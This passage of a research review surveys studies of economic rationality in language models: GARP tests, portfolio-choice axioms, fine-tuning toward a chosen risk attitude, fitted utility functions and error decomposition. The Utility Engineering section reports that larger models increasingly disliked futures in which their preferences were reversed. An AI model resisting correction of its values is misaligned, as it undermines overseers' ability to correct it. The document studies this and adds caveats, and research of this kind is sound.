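Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can miss a conflict. Suppose both goods cost $1, and the agent buys (3, 1) when (1, 3) would also cost $4. Then the price of the second good rises to $2, and the agent buys (1, 3) for $7 when (3, 1) would cost $5. These purchases conflict, but the conflict disappears for any e below 1, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties in cost practically never happen if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range.

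In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four areas: risk, waiting, food, and choices that affect other people. According to Andrews, its average consistency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

However, the tests had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and an agent is unlikely to produce a conflict by chance in a small test. In the example with $9, an agent that picked a random point on each budget line would produce a conflict only one time in nine, because each purchase has to land in the third of its line that the other budget also covers. Over 25 separate pairs of budgets like this, it would avoid every conflict only about 5% of the time. Andrews accepts that the tests were demanding enough for their purpose, but suggests that richer ones could reveal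 more.

People find richer tests difficult. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) examines an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them avoided every conflict, and the average index was 0.870. That average is not directly comparable with GPT-3.5's, and the paper cites research showing that the index depends heavily on the test's design.

Consistency also depends on the prompt. Andrews reports a 2025 finding by Wen that language models satisfied GARP much less often when the prompt gave them a specialised role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed throughout a test, since it isn't clear that a model playing two different people should give matching answers.

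A perfect GARP score does not show that an agent maximises expected utility. GARP concerns choices among bundles of goods, so an agent could always satisfy it and still make the pair of Allais choices that violates expected utility theory.

### Six tests with investment portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, and the model had to answer with a single letter. A language model scores each possible next piece of text before it picks one. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly for the seven models with public parameters. For the five private models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they relied mostly on repeated answers.

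They tested six properties and scored each from 0 to 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the twelve models.

| Property | What the model had to do | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
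| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Most of these properties differ from the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms they are named after. "Completeness" here means following the answer format, so a model with no preference between two portfolios could still score 1. The continuity test changes return and risk gradually instead of mixing gambles, and the independence test adds a third option instead of giving both options the same chance of some other result. Only transitivity has roughly its usual meaning. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who tested the four axioms directly and found widespread violations,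 though models that reasoned longer complied much better.

The models did worst when irrelevant details of the menu changed. When offered two identical portfolios, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.072 for reflexivity, meaning it gave one of the letters about 96% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

Favouring whichever portfolio comes first could do harm if the portfolios were merely similar. Suppose a model's scores for portfolios X, Y and Z are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the first portfolio in the prompt gets a bonus of 1. A trader who controls the order can get the model to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and so run a money pump. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity test would not detect this, because they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove the effect of position. In this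 example, averaging gives a perfectly transitive ranking of Z, then Y, then X. High transitivity scores therefore describe a model's preferences after correcting for order, not necessarily the choices it would make in a single conversation.

Adding a clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two over the other. The score for this effect is 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the odds between the original two change. Google's Gemma 4 averaged 0.122, which corresponds to about a 15-fold change. A change of that size doesn't necessarily change the choice, because odds of 1,000 to 1 could fall to 67 to 1 and still favour the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences.

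### Giving a model a chosen attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a simple utility function to each model's choices:

utility = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. This difference is large enough to change which portfolio a model chooses. Suppose a safe portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. With β at 0.003, the safe portfolio has a utility of about 4.6 and the risky one 7, so the model chooses the risky one. With β at 0.011, the utilities are about 3.6 and −1, so it chooses the safe one.

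Neither attitude is a mistake, but a client might have a different one. Buchanan and Foster therefore trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular β. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly an agent with that β should prefer one to the other. They then adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its scores and this target. They made one version nearly indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and another moderately averse to it (β = 0.0045).

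On portfolios not used in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Judging by the standard errors that Buchanan and Foster report, both targets fall outside the estimates' margins of error, although they write that both fall within them. The estimates are still close enough for most practical purposes.

Training also made the model treat identical portfolios almost equally, raising its reflexivity score from 0.836 to about 0.99. Other scores rose in some cases and fell in others. For example, the score for ignoring a worse third portfolio rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the version nearly indifferent to risk, but fell to 0.800 in the other version.

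Training can therefore move a model close to a particular utility function, at least in a small world of portfolios, but the researchers chose that function. The original model was already fairly consistent, and consistency gave no reason to prefer one value of β over another. Buchanan and Foster also limit their claims to the preference a model shows before it has a chance to reason.

### Training directly on consistency

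Andrews proposes a way to make models more consistent without choosing their utility function for them. A computer generates betting and spending problems, the model answers them, and training penalises any conflict between its answers. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the method compares the model's answers only with each other.

For beliefs, the penalty is the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee for each dollar staked. The agent that gave rain and dry weather a 60% chance each lost 20 cents on two $1 tickets, so its penalty would be 0.1. For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index, or 1/3 in the example with $9. Andrews also describes a combined penalty for investments that pay out in different circumstances. It is zero only if one set of probabilities and one utility function that isn't risk-seeking explain all the choices. He found no published study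 that had tested language models this way.

These penalties rest on theorems showing that a model's answers satisfy the conditions if and only if they maximise at least one suitable utility function. A list of known biases offers no similar guarantee, because a model could pass every test on the list and still fail a new one. But Andrews's guarantee covers only the answers a model has already given, so the model could still be inconsistent on new problems.

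A model can also avoid the penalties without giving sensible answers. It could avoid the purchase penalty by always spending its whole budget on the first good, and the belief penalty by being certain that it will rain every day. Andrews therefore recommends the penalties only alongside other training signals.

Aguiar and Kashaev objected that the penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone would have to decide how much weight to give it, and that the efficiency index might be too unreliable to use as a target. They preferred to train on examples, so they generated purchases by 50,000 imaginary shoppers who all satisfied GARP and used them to train Chronos-2, a model that forecasts sequences of numbers. Its error in predicting what the 154 real people would buy next fell by 31%, even though most of those people violated GARP. This was a test of forecasting, so it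 doesn't show that a model trained on consistent examples would make consistent choices itself.

Consistency sometimes improves even when it isn't the aim of training. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts of real events and found that its forecasts also became harder to exploit with sure-profit bets. This supports Naudé's view that machines which learn from their mistakes become more rational, but only as applied to beliefs, which events can prove wrong.

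### Utility functions in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences over much more than money. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 language models many pairs of these states and asked which state in each pair they would prefer.

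The same model sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and standard deviations σ(x) and σ(y), the model picks x with probability

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²]),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. With averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, for example, the model picks x about 92% of the time. If one set of averages and standard deviations predicts most of a model's choices, the model has a fairly stable ranking.

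The fit improved steadily with model size. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected-utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

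Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Larger models also more strongly disliked futures in which someone had reversed their preferences, as Omohundro predicted rational agents would. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the models resist such changes in practice.

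Andrews considers the strength of these findings contested. He cites *Incoherent values?* (2026), in which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar ran further stress tests on language models' preferences and found substantial inconsistency.

Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so the fitted preferences may be more consistent than the answers a model gives in one order. Cycles are also less likely when outcomes differ greatly. Few agents would cycle among a parrot, a thousand lives and a small change in tax law, so a low rate of cycles in random triples is weak evidence of consistency in close decisions.

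The results for larger models were less favourable on their test of waiting for money. An agent discounts *exponentially* if each extra month of delay reduces the value of a payment by the same proportion. Larger models fitted this pattern less well and came closer to the *hyperbolic* discounting common in people, in which each extra month matters less the further off the payment is.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, as in Bini and colleagues' waiting question. If the agent changes its mind on day 30 and wants the $100 instead, a trader could charge it for the switch. Larger models ranked outcomes more consistently, but they also moved towards hyperbolic discounting, a human pattern that can make an agent's choices inconsistent over time.

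### Preferred outcomes and effort

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities predict how well a model works. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and four kinds of outcome. Three kinds were lives saved, sorted by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was government policies. They fitted utilities separately for each of the 28 combinations of a model and a kind of outcome, then predicted choices left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% in every combination.

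They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome was from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it was from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two entries was better, without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

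An agent that wanted the preferred outcome should have worked harder for it. Over 8,400 pairs of entries, the quality was practically the same. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of contests won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | One it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
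| A plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" at the task | Calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The preferred outcome did so in none.

The plea improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Weak incentives also seem unlikely to explain the result, because larger gaps in utility did not lead to larger gaps in quality, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a contest with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

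The models may also not have believed the offer, which is harder to rule out. Even an agent with strong preferences would have no reason to work for a sponsor it thought was imaginary. The models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so they did not simply ignore the text about it. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may have been a trained reaction to harmful requests rather than a judgement about consequences.

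Preferences predict some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Recommending a charity is close to answering a question about which charity is better, whereas writing a better translation so that a charity gets money requires the model to treat the translation as a means to that end.

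The fitted utility functions therefore describe well how models answer questions about their preferences. An expected-utility maximiser would apply the same function to every decision, including how much care to take over an essay. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost, and they accept that preferences could motivate models in other settings.

### Systematic and random errors

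A model can also fail to serve a consistent goal by doing something different each time it attempts the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on each task, usually at least 30 times, and split the models' errors into a systematic part (squared bias) and a random part (variance). The systematic part is the error in a model's average answer, and the random part is how much its answers vary around that average. A cognitive bias that pushes a model towards the same wrong answer every time would belong to the systematic part.

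For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each automatic check of the program as 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. If a model passes a check with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a systematic part, (1 − p)², and a random part, p(1 − p).

| Chance of passing | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
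| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the random share *error-incoherence*. A higher share doesn't mean a model is worse or even more erratic. Between the last two rows of the table, the random part falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but its share rises because the systematic part falls by a larger proportion.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The random share was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same science question or coding task. The longer attempts still had a much higher random share than the shorter ones, although both were about equally successful.

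On a general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both random and systematic. On easy questions, larger models also had a smaller share of random errors. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, but that share stayed the same or rose with model size because systematic errors shrank faster than random ones.

Hägele and colleagues found the same thing in a simpler setting. They trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their systematic error fell much faster than their random error. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently over many steps.

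This complicates the prediction that learning machines will become rational. Making a model larger could remove much of its systematic error, including its cognitive biases, but still leave it unreliable on long tasks. The remaining errors would resemble accidents more than human biases, which an observer can predict.

Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones, at least when a model can try again. Averaging E independent answers divides the random part by E but doesn't change the systematic part. In the middle row of the table, averaging eight answers would cut the random part from 0.24 to 0.03 and its share of the error from 60% to 16%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world. An agent sending an email, for example, can't send eight versions and average them. A larger reasoning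 budget slightly reduced the random share in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it is more likely to behave erratically than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion goes further than their results, which come from tasks with clear right answers. They acknowledge that systematic error could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing in training. A model that learns such a reward perfectly would make the same mistake every time.

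### Consistency, accuracy and goals

A model that gives the same wrong answer in every run has no random error, and it could have consistent preferences but false beliefs. Accurate forecasts can also be inconsistent. If the true chances of rain and dry weather are 70% and 30%, forecasts of 71% and 31% are nearly perfect, but they add up to 102% and so allow a Dutch book.

A consistent set of answers also doesn't show that an agent is pursuing anything. A program could store a ranking of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes and, given any pair, print the higher-ranked one. Its answers would never form a cycle, and a fitted utility function would predict all of them, yet the program would do nothing to bring about any of the outcomes. Accurate answers don't show that an agent is pursuing something either, since a pocket calculator gets every sum right without wanting anything.

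Separating systematic from random error also doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal. A model that always picks the last option on a list makes systematic errors, but they come from a crude habit rather than a wrong goal. An archer with an unsteady hand misses at random despite having a clear goal.

To find out whether an agent has a goal, a researcher has to change what its actions lead to and see whether the actions change too. Moving the coin in a video game tests this for an agent that always runs to the right, and Zhou and Ackerman's contests test it for a model that writes essays. Each model in the contests wrote only one short piece. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that developers train to complete long tasks, because that training rewards agents for what their actions achieve.
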